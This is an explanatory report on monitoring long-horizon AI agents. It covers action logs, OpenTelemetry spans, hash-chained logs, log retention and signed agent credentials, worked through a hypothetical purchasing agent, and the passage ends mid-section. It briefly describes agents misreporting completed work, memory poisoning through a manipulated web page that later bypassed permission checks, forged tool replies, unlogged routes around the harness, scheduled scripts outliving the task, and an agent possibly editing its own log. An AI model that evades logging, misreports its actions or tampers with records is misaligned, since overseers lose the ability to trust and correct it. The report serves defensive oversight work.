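# Monitoring long-horizon AI agents: action logs, readable reasoning, and safeguards for single agents and groups

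## Long-horizon agents and what can be observed of them

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, with limited human direction. For example, a system that drafts an email, sends it, reads the reply and books a flight is an agent, but a chatbot that only drafts the email is not. Companies already use agents to write software, process documents and answer customers, and some of these agents now deal directly with other companies' agents. A long-horizon agent works through many steps of a task, for hours or days, before a person checks the result.

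Nobody watches a long-horizon agent the whole time, so the people responsible for it rely on records of what it did, what it wrote while working and what it exchanged with other agents. Monitoring means collecting those records and examining them early enough to act on a problem.

Some parties can see more of an agent's records than others. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes the deployer, which operates an agent and serves it to users, from the service provider, which runs an outside system the agent uses, such as a flight-booking site. The deployer can generally see everything the agent outputs, while the service provider sees only the part that involves its own service.

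### How an agent works

A present-day agent is built around a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. On its own, the model can't open a file or send a payment, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next. The software around it, called the harness, lets it take such actions and carry information between calls. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes the result as a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the outcome and repeats.

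One pass through the loop goes roughly like this. The harness sends the model its instructions, a description of the available tools and the history of the task so far. The model writes some reasoning and then a tool call, a short structured piece of text that names a tool and gives its inputs ("read this file"). The harness compares the call with the agent's permissions, and for risky calls it may wait for a person to approve. Then it executes the call, adds the result to the history and sends the longer history back to the model. The full sequence of inputs, reasoning, tool calls and results is the agent's trajectory. (Reid and colleagues call the layer that supplies tools and memory the scaffold. Everyday usage mostly lumps it in with the harness.)

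A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and the history of a task with thousands of steps will usually exceed it. The common remedy is compaction, in which the model summarizes the earlier work as the history nears the limit, and the harness replaces the original text with the summary. Every later step depends on that summary. If it leaves out an instruction such as "pay only after delivery", the agent carries on as though nobody had given it. An investigator has to know which version of the history the model was working from, because the deployer's full record may contain an instruction that was missing from the model's context.

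Many agents also have a memory, usually files or a database where the model stores notes that outlast the context window. An agent can start sub-agents. For each one, the harness opens a new model session with its own instructions and context window, and often passes only the final answer back to the parent. Chan and colleagues point out that each sub-agent is another possible point of failure or attack, and that stopping an agent may require stopping its sub-agents. In 2024 they knew of no method for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent.

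### How long agents work

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI capabilities, publishes the best-known figures on task length in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which it updates from time to time. Its researchers estimate how long skilled professionals need for each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They run each agent six times on every task and fit a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

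The 16 hours measure a task's difficulty by how long it would take a person, not how long the model runs unaided. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 16-hour task might take an agent a few hours. The 50% is a success rate across tasks, and a model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

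There is less evidence on how long agents actually run. Anthropic analysed millions of interactions with its models and found that the longest uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code, its programming agent, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in the three months to January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that existing models could handle more autonomy than people give them. These figures are old for this field and cover only one product. They also measure only uninterrupted work, whereas an agent used in a business may spend most of its time waiting for people to reply.

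Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizon figures using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps.

METR updated its measurements in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of press coverage, the update added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models kept improving quickly on tasks where a program can check the answer but remained weaker on tasks that take judgement. In *The Most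 Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that horizons on messy real work are far shorter than extrapolations from METR's chart imply, and that the gap is growing.

Naam may well be right about forecasting, but that does little to reduce the need for monitoring, because an agent that fails at step 1,500 of a long task has still taken 1,500 steps, some of them in other people's systems.

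### A purchase over three days

Suppose a firm has an AI purchasing agent. On Monday the agent reads an email from a supplier who wants to raise the price of a part by 8%. It opens the contract in the firm's cloud storage and finds that increases are capped at 3%. On Tuesday it starts a sub-agent to bargain with the supplier's agent. On Wednesday it pays the agreed price through the firm's bank.

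The storage company has a record that someone opened a file, the bank has a record of a payment, and the supplier has the bargaining messages. Only the firm can connect these, and only if it kept the material. By Wednesday, all that remains of the contract in the agent's context may be one sentence in a summary.

UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduces a May 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that researches AI risks. The institute's researchers interviewed 25 experts and reviewed the literature, and identified four "oversight surfaces" that a person could examine: internal activations, chain of thought, external actions and communication between agents.

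Internal activations are the numbers inside the model's network as it processes text. While the purchasing agent reads the supplier's email, they might indicate that the model is treating a sentence in the email as an order from its owner. To find out, somebody has to train a detector, called a probe, on the activations. Jordan Taylor, the lead author of the institute's report, writes in its summary that simple probes are starting to appear in production, while the more advanced techniques remain experimental. If the firm rents its model over the internet, it typically never sees the activations, because they stay on the model company's computers.

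The chain of thought is the text that a reasoning model writes before it answers or acts. In the example, it might contain "the contract allows 3%, so 8% is out of the question". *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains why this text could reveal more than the final answer. During reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for its final result and do not directly supervise the reasoning, so the reasoning may contain things that training discourages in the output, including an intent to misbehave. According to Taylor's summary, the chain of thought is currently the most informative monitoring signal, though changes in how developers build and train models could make it less informative.

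External actions are what the agent does to systems outside itself, such as opening the email, reading the contract or sending the payment. Taylor describes monitoring actions alone as a minimum, suited to cases where the harmful act is obviously incriminating. A transfer to an unknown bank account is obviously incriminating, but paying 3% more when the supplier would have settled for 1% is not. The experts the institute interviewed disagree on whether watching actions, together with measures such as blocking or rolling back suspicious ones, would be enough to prevent harm.

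Communication between agents covers the sub-agent's messages to the supplier's agent and the purchasing agent's instructions to its sub-agent. At present, agents mostly exchange text, which a person can read. The firm can read both sides of the negotiation but not the reasoning of the supplier's agent.

The division into four surfaces could be drawn differently. The abstract of the full report, *Loss of Oversight* by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, lists five sources of oversight signal. Two of them, memory architectures and training for honesty, have no surface of their own in the shorter account. Memory clearly matters in the example, because what the agent noted on Monday shapes what it does on Wednesday.

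Different records of an agent's behavior are most useful in combination. Suppose the chain of thought contains the line "I have checked the contract", but the storage company has no record of anyone opening the file. Either record alone would look fine, but together they suggest that the agent did not check the contract.

### Seeing, explaining and stopping

Observability is the extent to which outsiders can work out what an agent did, and why, from the records it leaves. It is similar to what Chan and colleagues call visibility, which is information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. They distinguish visibility from explainability, the ability to understand why a system produced a particular output. Interpretability, in the usual technical sense, is the study of a model's internal computation.

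If the purchasing agent sends £40,000 to the wrong account, good observability lets the firm find the payment, the step that triggered it and the email that contained the account number. These records partly explain the error by showing the events that led to it. Explaining the model's output would require showing why the model used that number instead of the one in the contract. An interpretability researcher would look for the mechanism in the network, and might not find it. The firm can fix its payment process without waiting for that explanation.

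Containment, unlike monitoring, limits what the agent can do. Even a perfect log would not have blocked the payment, but a £10,000 limit at the bank would have, with or without logs. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) draws a similar distinction between oversight and control, and takes its definition of control from the management literature: "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action".

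Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, lists four components of effective oversight of agents: knowledge of what the system can and can't do, sufficient observation, meaningful control and timely intervention. Observability provides the second component, sufficient observation, and helps with the other three. It doesn't guarantee them, since a firm may see that an agent has used the wrong account number but discover it too late to intervene.

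### Why length matters

Suppose that each step carries a 0.1% chance of a reportable event, something the firm would want to know about, such as the agent opening a file it shouldn't. The chance of at least one event over *n* steps is 1 − 0.999^*n*. This is about 9.5% for 100 steps, just over 50% for 693 steps, and about 86% for 2,000 steps, which would average two events.

Lowering the chance for the whole 2,000-step task to 1% would require a rate of about one in 200,000 per step. Reading everything isn't realistic either, because at 30 seconds a step, a person would need nearly 17 hours to review one such task.

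The 0.1% is an assumption, and the formula treats every step as equally risky and independent of the others. Real agents' errors can cluster. If a compaction drops the contract's price cap on Monday, every later step that depends on the cap is at risk. With the same average of two events per task, one task in ten could have twenty events and the rest none, and the chance of at least one event in a task would be 10% instead of 86%. Readers therefore shouldn't rely much on the exact figure. But under either pattern, if the rate per step stays fixed, doubling a task's length doubles the average number of events, and a person who checks only the final result will miss most of the places where they happened.

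This kind of counting misses some harms. Chan and colleagues describe impacts that are delayed, because the agent pursues a long-term goal, or diffuse, meaning hard to observe in any one case and most apparent in aggregate. Their example is an agent that screens, interviews and hires staff for a company over a long period. A bias in its choices could become entrenched before anybody noticed, and the worst of it might show only in a comparison across many companies. Similarly, a purchasing agent might pay one supplier 1% too much on each of 400 orders, always within the contract. No single step would be a reportable event, so somebody would have to compare the orders months later to find the overpayment.

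### One agent or many

Most of the protections mentioned so far are per-agent safeguards, which apply to a single agent through its training, its permissions or a monitor that examines its records. A collective safeguard applies to a group of agents through shared rules, sanctions, reputation or common protocols. Collective safeguards also include norms, which are rules of conduct that members of a group expect one another to follow and that they enforce through their reactions to one another's behavior.

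The case for collective safeguards starts with failures that arise from the combined behaviour of several agents. Chan and colleagues cite the flash crash of 2010, in which automated trading programs fell into a destabilising feedback loop, and warn that agents built on the same model could share weaknesses. If a dozen suppliers used bargaining agents built on the same model, those agents might all respond to an offer in the same way and keep prices high without communicating, and a monitor on each agent could find nothing wrong.

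The other difficulty is that a firm may not control every agent its own agents deal with. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by how much governance the agents share. In the first, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, and in the third, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. The purchasing agent and its sub-agent belong to the first tier, and the firm can shut both down at any time. The supplier's agent falls in the second tier if the two companies trade on a marketplace with common rules, and in the third if they found each other online. If that agent starts making false claims about delivery dates, the firm cannot retrain it, restrict its permissions or read its reasoning. It can complain to the marketplace, if there is one, or switch suppliers.

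## Action logs: what to record, and how to keep the record intact

If the supplier later claims that the purchasing agent agreed to the full 8% increase, the firm can answer only from its records. The most basic of these is the action log, a time-ordered record of what an agent did to systems outside itself. Software companies have kept logs for decades, mostly to find out why a program crashed. An agent's log must also show who authorised a payment and whether the agent still had its instructions when it paid.

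### One logged step

Take the payment on Wednesday. The part used to cost £10, the firm orders 800 of them, and the two agents have settled on a 2% rise, so the agent pays £8,160. A usable log entry for that step would have eight fields:

- Time: Wednesday 09:00:04, by the harness's clock.
- Agent and version: purchasing agent 2.3, plus the name of the model it ran on.
- Request: the manager's instruction from Monday, or a pointer to it.
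- Tool and arguments: the payment tool, £8,160, the supplier's account number.
- Credential: the firm's payment key number 4, which can pay up to £10,000.
- Permission decision: allowed, because the supplier is known and the amount is under the limit.
- Result: the bank's reply, "accepted", with a reference number.
- Effect: £8,160 left the firm's account, according to the bank's own statement.

The value of some of these fields may not be obvious until something goes wrong. The version matters because the software may be updated during a three-day task, so the version that read the contract may differ from the one that made the payment. The credential shows which key to cancel and what else the agent could have done with it. The permission decision matters most when permission was denied, because a log of only successful calls would omit, for example, twenty failed attempts to open the payroll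 folder.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a similar list, with a few refinements. The list has separate entries for the action the model proposed and the command that ran, since the harness may change a call before executing it. It also includes the versions of the agent's tools, fingerprints of the documents the agent had read and, for a sub-agent, who delegated the task and with what authority.

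They deliberately leave out the model's reasoning, arguing that the text varies between models and versions and raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and that the model company's contract may forbid customers to log it. This choice is defensible for a record meant to settle disputes, but an investigator has to look elsewhere for the agent's stated reasons.

Fixed fields make a log much easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues searched synthetic data for which safety checks had fired and which agent had delegated what. When they searched by field, every result was relevant. With plain text search, 1.3% of the results were relevant for the safety checks and 7.7% for the delegations.

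### Traces and spans

A chronological log doesn't show which job each step belongs to, especially when several sub-agents run at once. Engineers solve this with traces, which record each operation as a span with a start time, an end time and its own ID. Each span also carries a trace ID, shared by all operations in the same job, and the ID of its parent span, which records the operation that started this one. Software can then use these IDs to rebuild the job as a tree.

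OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes common formats for this kind of record, has drafted conventions for AI. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define an "invoke_agent" span, which records an agent's run and has fields for the agent's identifier, name and version. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* cover the operations inside the run, including a span for each model call and an "execute_tool" span for each tool call. When the purchasing agent starts its sub-agent, the sub-agent's run can appear as another "invoke_agent" span, with the purchasing agent's span as its parent.

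The parent number shows which operation started another, but not where an operation's information came from. If the account number for the payment came from an email, the spans for reading the email and making the payment are siblings under the same run, and nothing in the tree shows that the payment used data from the email.

A bigger problem is that the April 2026 text makes the arguments and result of a tool call "opt-in" fields, along with the prompts and the model's answers. A firm that installs the standard tooling and changes nothing would learn that its agent called the payment tool at 09:00, but not how much it paid or to whom. OpenTelemetry leaves this content out by default because it is often large and likely to include personal data. For production systems where volume or sensitivity is a concern, it recommends storing the content elsewhere, under separate access controls, and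 putting only a reference on the span. The tool span also has no standard field for the credential or the permission decision, so the firm has to add its own.

The conventions are unfinished, and both documents are marked "Development". OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, a notice on the old page, redirects readers to a new repository. According to Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post on a software vendor's blog, the move happened in June 2026 and the new repository had no official release by 21 August. Field names may still change, so a firm that keeps logs for months should record which version of the conventions it used.

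### The purchase as a log

A fuller log of the purchase might contain the entries below. A real task would have hundreds more between them, each with all eight fields.

| Entry (parent) | Time | Who acted | Action | Permission | Result and outside effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | Mon 09:00 | Manager | Gives the task: "Settle the new price. Pay only after delivery." | Manager may assign purchases | Agent 2.3 starts |
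| 2 (1) | Mon 09:01 | Agent | Reads the supplier's email | Allowed, read only | Supplier asks for 8% more; mail server marks the email as read |
| 3 (1) | Mon 09:03 | Agent | Opens the contract | Allowed, read only | Cap is 3%; storage company logs the access |
| 4 (1) | Mon 09:04 | Agent | Writes to memory: "Cap is 3%", source entry 3 | Allowed | Note saved; no outside effect |
| 5 (1) | Tue 10:00 | Harness | Compacts the history | None needed | Summary keeps the cap, drops "pay only after delivery" |
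| 6 (1) | Tue 10:01 | Agent | Starts a sub-agent to bargain, limit 3% | Allowed; sub-agent may send messages but not pay | Sub-agent starts |
| 7 (6) | Tue 11:20 | Sub-agent | Accepts a 2% rise | Allowed | Supplier's agent confirms £8,160 |
| 8 (1) | Wed 09:00 | Agent | Pays £8,160 | Allowed, under £10,000 | Bank accepts and records the transfer |

The parts haven't arrived by Wednesday, so the payment breaks the manager's instruction. A log of tool calls alone would contain entries 2, 3, 7, 8 and perhaps 6, all of them permitted and successful. The cause appears only in entry 5.

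### Whose record of the effect

When it finishes, the agent may write to the manager, "I have paid the supplier £8,160." The model generates this message from whatever its context window holds at the time. The message can be false because the call failed and a later summary omitted the failure, because the model misread the reply, or because the model claimed work it never did. The bank's record comes from a separate process that doesn't involve the model, so the same mistake is unlikely to appear in both.

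Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, have the harness write every log record because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. Bindschaedler and colleagues likewise define the effect of an action as its observable outcome, such as a returned value or a changed file, and exclude the agent's interpretation of that outcome.

Even the harness's copy of the bank's reply is weaker evidence than the bank's ledger, because "accepted" might mean only that the bank has queued the transfer. Tools can also return wrong data without an error message. In one benchmark that Shah and Kathrotia cite, agents recovered worst from this kind of failure because they trusted the output.

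Tool replies can be forged too. In a replay of recorded agent runs, a single planted line of text defeated a simple check on the source of content in most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. The researchers fixed this by matching each tool reply to a call that was actually sent, instead of trusting a label inside the text.

The outside record is also limited, because the storage company can prove that someone opened the contract but not that the model took the 3% clause into account. Chan and colleagues suggest that both the deployer and the tool provider keep logs, since the deployer's are better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour and the tool provider's are better for understanding the tool's effects. Matching these logs across companies is a separate problem.

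### What ordinary logs leave out

Shah and Kathrotia, who work at Google, argue that many failures happen when information moves between the model's context, stored history, memory and the outside world. They want the harness to record each of these moves, including several that most logging tools ignore.

Compaction, which shortens an agent's context, can drop the user's constraints. In one set of tests, compaction methods kept on average only 17% of them. Extracting the constraints in a separate pass and pinning them in place preserved most of them. A proposed record for each compaction lists which constraints and identifiers survived and links to the full earlier transcript.

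Notes that an agent saves to memory can carry hidden instructions or errors into later sessions. In one experiment, a web agent read a manipulated product page, saved the instructions hidden in it, and later recalled them on other websites, bypassing permission checks. Many memory systems also merge old notes periodically. In 48 of 49 tested combinations of memory system and model, the merged note kept a claim but lost the limits on its use. For example, "The supplier says the cap no longer applies" becomes "the cap no longer applies". A useful record of a memory write therefore includes the note's source and how far to trust it.

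When a harness rewinds an agent to an earlier point, this can also leave a gap in the record, because the server that runs the model may still hold a processed form of the discarded text. This leftover data changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 audited cases, even though the text was no longer in the request.

Sub-agents and background jobs are harder to log because they do things the parent agent doesn't observe. For a sub-agent, the record should include the task, the permissions passed down and the answer returned. For a background job, suppose the purchasing agent writes and schedules a small script that checks prices every night. The harness logs one tool call, "run this command". The script then runs for weeks, long after the agent's task has ended, and may contact outside systems without going through the harness. At a minimum, the log should include the job's number, its credential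 and the log entry for the command that launched it, and the job should have its own log.

How to catch such activity depends on where the logging software runs. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and found that most logging happens inside the agent's own software. Logging there can capture context, such as which task a call belongs to, but it covers only the parts that somebody has instrumented. Other systems watch from outside, at a network gateway or in the core of the operating system. They can catch the nightly script, but someone has to work out which agent it belonged to. Only a few of the reviewed systems combine both approaches. The review also found that logs record permissions and links between agents less consistently than inputs and outputs.

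Shah and Kathrotia tested their own scheme on 240 multi-step trajectories, half of them normal and half with a deliberately inserted fault. The six kinds of fault included a dropped constraint and an approval reused after a rollback.

| Type of log | Faults detected | False alarms on normal runs | Faults traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry-style spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
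| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, fixed checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, with model-based checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

These numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because the same two people designed the faults, the records and the checks, and the records contain exactly the fields that the faults disturb. If a log has no field for how often an approval has been used, for example, checking it can't reveal an approval used twice. So the test supports the modest claim that you can't find a fault in a field you didn't record. It doesn't show that these records would catch 98% of the failures of real agents, which nobody has measured. Removing fields from the scheme was more informative. Without the links showing where each piece of content came from, the share of faults traced to the right step fell to 48.3%.

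### Making changes to the log visible

After a bad payment, several parties might want to change the log: an employee who carelessly approved it, a firm facing a claim, an intruder, or possibly the agent itself. Making the log tamper-evident doesn't stop them from changing it, but it makes the changes detectable.

The basic tool is a hash function, written *H*, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. Change one character of the data and the fingerprint comes out completely different, and nobody knows a practical way to construct other data with the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each entry also covers the one before it. If *e*(*i*) is entry number *i*, then

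*h*(*i*) = *H*(*h*(*i*−1), *e*(*i*)).

Suppose somebody edits entry 5 of the purchase log to make it look as if the summary kept the instruction about delivery. The recomputed fingerprint *h*(5) no longer matches the stored one. Each later fingerprint covers the one before it, so *h*(6), *h*(7) and *h*(8) don't match either. Deleting or swapping entries in the middle breaks the chain in the same way.

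An intruder can edit entry 5 and then recalculate every fingerprint after it, which takes a computer almost no time and leaves the chain consistent. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system that logs every permission decision in such a chain, says that if a privileged user rewrites the whole table, the change can be detected only by comparing the table with a copy of the latest fingerprint held elsewhere. Detecting that someone has cut off the end of the log requires the same comparison. The firm therefore has to deposit the latest fingerprint outside at regular intervals. If it does so every hour, an intruder can still rewrite up to an hour of history without being detected.

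A chain is inefficient when an outsider wants to check one entry. To prove to the bank that entry 8 belongs to a log of a million entries, the firm might have to hand over a very long run of fingerprints. A Merkle tree shortens the proof. The firm hashes every entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single fingerprint remains, called the root. With 2^20 (1,048,576) entries, that takes 20 rounds. To check one entry, the bank needs the entry and the neighbouring fingerprint from each round. At 32 bytes each, the 20 fingerprints total 640 bytes. The bank combines them with the entry's hash one after another and checks whether the result matches the root that the firm deposited earlier. It sees none of the firm's other entries.

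Neither technique is new. *Right to History* (2026) recounts that the public logs used to check the web's security certificates are built on Merkle trees, and that Crosby and Wallach showed that a proof for a log of 80 million events takes up only about 3 KB.

They also add little delay. The system that Bindschaedler and colleagues built uses both and adds about 48 microseconds per event, or about a tenth of a second over a 2,000-step task. It detected every edit, deletion and reordering in their tests on synthetic workloads. The system can also publish the roots on a public blockchain for $2.30 per 100,000 events, but the researchers say a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for internal audits. The blockchain is worthwhile when two companies are in dispute and hadn't agreed on a neutral party to hold the fingerprints.

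A log can be tamper-evident and still let a firm delete personal data. In *aiAuthZ*, the chain covers fingerprints of the content, not the content, so the firm can erase an old email and still prove that a decision was made about it.

### Who writes the log, and where

A hash chain can't show that an entry was false when it was written. If the harness records that the manager approved the payment and she didn't, the chain will still verify. It also can't reveal an action that was never logged, because the missing entry leaves no gap in the chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly list completeness as a non-goal, and they add that once an intruder controls the machine, nobody can trust the entries written from then on.

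To keep the log true and complete, the harness should write it rather than the model, for the reasons given above. The harness should send each entry to a separate machine, because an agent that can run commands on its own computer can generally edit files there, including a log file. It should send them through an account that can add entries but not change or delete them. It is also safer to write one entry before each action and another after it. If the harness logs only completed calls and crashes halfway through a payment, the money may have moved without any entry in the log.

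Shah and Kathrotia list two remaining side channels as open problems: an attacker could steer an agent onto a route that nobody logs, or flood the harness with events. An agent might take an unlogged route by, for example, sending a web request from inside a script instead of using the harness's web tool. Forcing all network traffic through a gateway that keeps its own log would help close this gap, as would regularly comparing the action log with outside records. If the bank's statement lists 41 payments and the action log has 40, the log is missing a payment.

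These measures protect the firm against its agent and against intruders, but they do less for the supplier, who has to trust the firm. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a log run by the operator may be tamper-evident and still require everyone to trust the operator. A confirmation of the disputed price that both companies stored at the time would be stronger evidence than either company's log.

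### How much to keep

Suppose each step produces 20 KB of new material, including a tool call, its result and some model output. A 2,000-step task then produces 40 MB. A company that runs 10,000 such tasks a day produces 400 GB a day, or about 73 TB over six months.

The 20 KB covers only what is new at each step. The model's full input also includes the history so far, and a history of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read) is roughly 400 KB of English text. A company that logs the full input at every step would store about 20 times as much, or nearly 1.5 petabytes, almost all of it repeated. It can avoid this by storing each piece once and referring to it by its fingerprint. Agents that work by looking at a screen also need storage for screenshots, which Shah and Kathrotia estimate at hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes per thousand records.

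Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, argue that if a bank logs every model call, reasoning step and tool call, keeping and processing the logs becomes impractically expensive. For storage alone, this seems overstated. At £20 per terabyte per month, a plausible assumption, storing 73 TB costs about £1,500 a month, or half a penny per task. Their claim is more convincing for processing, since somebody has to index, search and protect all that material, much of it confidential.

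Sampling cuts the volume of logs but is a poor fit for accountability. Srikumar and Nguyen point to network security, where companies learned to log perhaps one packet in a thousand. That works for estimating traffic. But an action log that keeps one step in a thousand has a 0.1% chance of containing the payment that someone later asks about, and it loses the connections between steps.

Keeping whole tasks is better. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 daily tasks contain a certain kind of bad payment, and the company keeps the complete logs of a random 1% of tasks. It has about a 10% chance of keeping at least one example on any given day, and about a 95% chance over 30 days. Sampling will probably reveal a recurring problem, but the sample will almost never include the particular case a customer complains about.

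Tiered retention keeps a short record of every step and fuller records of the important ones. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend setting the level of logging by risk, so that an agent checking loan applications is logged more closely than one summarising meetings. The same idea works within a single deployment. In Shah and Kathrotia's tests, an action record and an observation record together averaged about 1.1 KB, without the content. The company could keep those two records for every step for six months (4.1 TB), the full content of all tasks for 14 days (5.6 TB), and the full content of the riskiest 5% of tasks for the whole six months (3.7 TB). The total would be about 13 TB instead of 73 TB.

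| Approach | Stored after six months | Can it reconstruct a given payment? |
|---|---|---|
| Full logging | 73 TB | Yes |
| Random 1% of tasks, complete | 0.7 TB | 1% of the time |
| Tiered, as above | 13 TB | Always the action; the full content only if recent or high-risk |

Tiering looks like the sensible default, but the 14-day limit has two exceptions. If text from a task has gone into the agent's long-term memory, Shah and Kathrotia would keep the original for as long as that memory exists, because otherwise nobody can trace a bad note to its source. Some laws also set minimum retention periods.

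This approach is weakest when harm emerges slowly. Chan and colleagues note that logs may have to be kept long after an agent stops running, because its effects can appear late or a user may start a new agent with the old one's memory. Six months after the supplier was overpaid by 1% on 400 orders, the short records would still show every amount, but most of the emails and negotiations that might explain the overpayment would be gone.

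## Identifying agents and joining records across platforms

Four companies hold records of the purchase, and each one filed its part under its own numbers.

| Company | Its label for the event | What its record contains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | Trace ID and entry number | Instructions, tool calls, both sides of the bargaining | Why the supplier's agent settled for 2% |
| Storage company | Account name and file number | One opening of the contract, Monday 09:03 | Whether a person or an agent opened it, and for what task |
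| Supplier | Conversation number | The bargaining messages, perhaps its own agent's reasoning | The manager's wish to pay only after delivery |
| Bank | Payment reference | £8,160 paid with key number 4, Wednesday 09:00 | The contract, the bargaining and the manager's instruction |

An investigator could try to match these records by time, which works when traffic is light. Suppose the firm's staff and agents open 600 files an hour, and the two companies' clocks may differ by up to 30 seconds in either direction. The one-minute window around any log entry then contains ten file openings on average. The contract is easy to find by name, but if the agent also opened files that are missing from the firm's own log, nobody could tell those openings from the ones by staff.

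To match records reliably, companies need a label for the agent that they can all check and a task number that they all copy into their own logs. The label lets the storage company confirm that the purchasing agent opened a file, and the task number lets it tell which purchase the file was opened for. The task number isn't enough by itself, because someone other than the agent could have copied it and sent the request.

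### What an identifier attaches to

Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024 that deployers attach agent identifiers to some of their agents' outputs. An identifier shows that an AI agent is involved in an interaction, and possibly which one. The identifier for an image could be a watermark, though a determined user can often remove it. For a request to another company's software, it could be a header, a short line of text sent with the request. A purchase probably needs an identifier, and a request for computing power above some threshold might too.

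Someone also has to decide who can see the identifier and how specific it is. For the £8,160 payment, it could be visible to the bank, the supplier or both. A label that means only "an AI agent sent this" would satisfy a law requiring bots to identify themselves as bots, but it wouldn't help a bank identify which of a firm's forty agents sent a payment. A unique identifier for each running agent may require cryptographic proof of what software is running.

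The identifier can point to further information, which Chan and colleagues call an agent card. The purchasing agent's card might include security test results for its underlying model, the tools and permissions this particular agent has, and whether a person or another agent started it. It could also name the user, the developers and the company whose computers it runs on. The bank could read the card before paying and refuse an agent that lacked certain security guarantees. A regulator could use it afterwards. In their example, people report an agent that is running a financial scam, and the regulator matches the identifier on its transactions to a card and asks the deployer to investigate or shut it down. (A fuller card also reveals more about the user, a cost that belongs with the other privacy questions.)

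This was a proposal, and it left open how a bank would verify the information on the card. Engineers have since worked on this problem mostly by adapting tools that already secure websites and company logins.

### Credentials that narrow at each hand-over

A signed credential is a statement that the recipient can check without contacting the sender. The firm's identity server writes a statement such as "this is purchasing agent 2.3, authorised to pay up to £10,000; valid until 10:00" and signs it with a private key that only the server holds. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the server issued the statement and that nobody has altered it.

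*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists existing standards that a company could use to identify agents and control their access. OAuth issues tokens, which are credentials that grant limited access. OpenID Connect builds on OAuth to establish who is signing in. SPIFFE gives cryptographic identities to running programs, and SCIM creates and cancels identities across many systems at once.

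The firm still has to decide whose identity the agent uses. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, gives a sensible rule in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026). An agent that does a job for the whole business, such as sorting support tickets, should run under its own identity. An agent that does a task for one person should also have its own identity, but each request should carry that person's identity too. The agent can then do only what both it and the person are allowed to do, and both names appear in the logs.

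If *U* is everything the user may do and *A* is everything the agent may do, the agent acting for that user may do only what is in both sets, *U* ∩ *A*. If it passes part of the task to a sub-agent with permissions *S*, the sub-agent may do only what is in *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *S*, so delegation never adds permissions.

An agent requests a token for its sub-agent by presenting its own token to the identity server. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, standardised this exchange in 2020. The new token has a field called "act" for the current actor, and earlier actors can be nested inside it.

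Two industry websites disagree about how well this method handles longer chains of delegation. Attribit ID's *Security leaders* describes a newer IETF draft that uses the same field and claims that it makes the chain attributable at every hop. NHIMG's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance* argues that such methods work when one actor stands in for another, but don't fully settle what happens when agent A delegates to B and B then calls C. Neither is a neutral authority, and they are probably both partly right. The token can hold the whole chain, but under the 2020 standard, only the current actor counts when the recipient decides whether to allow a request. Earlier actors are included just for information, so a bank could process the payment correctly and never store the middle of the chain. The standard also doesn't require the new token to have narrower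 permissions than the old one, so the firm has to configure its server to refuse anything broader.

### Signed web requests

These tokens work inside the firm because every system there trusts the firm's identity server, but an outside website with no relationship with the firm has no reason to trust that server.

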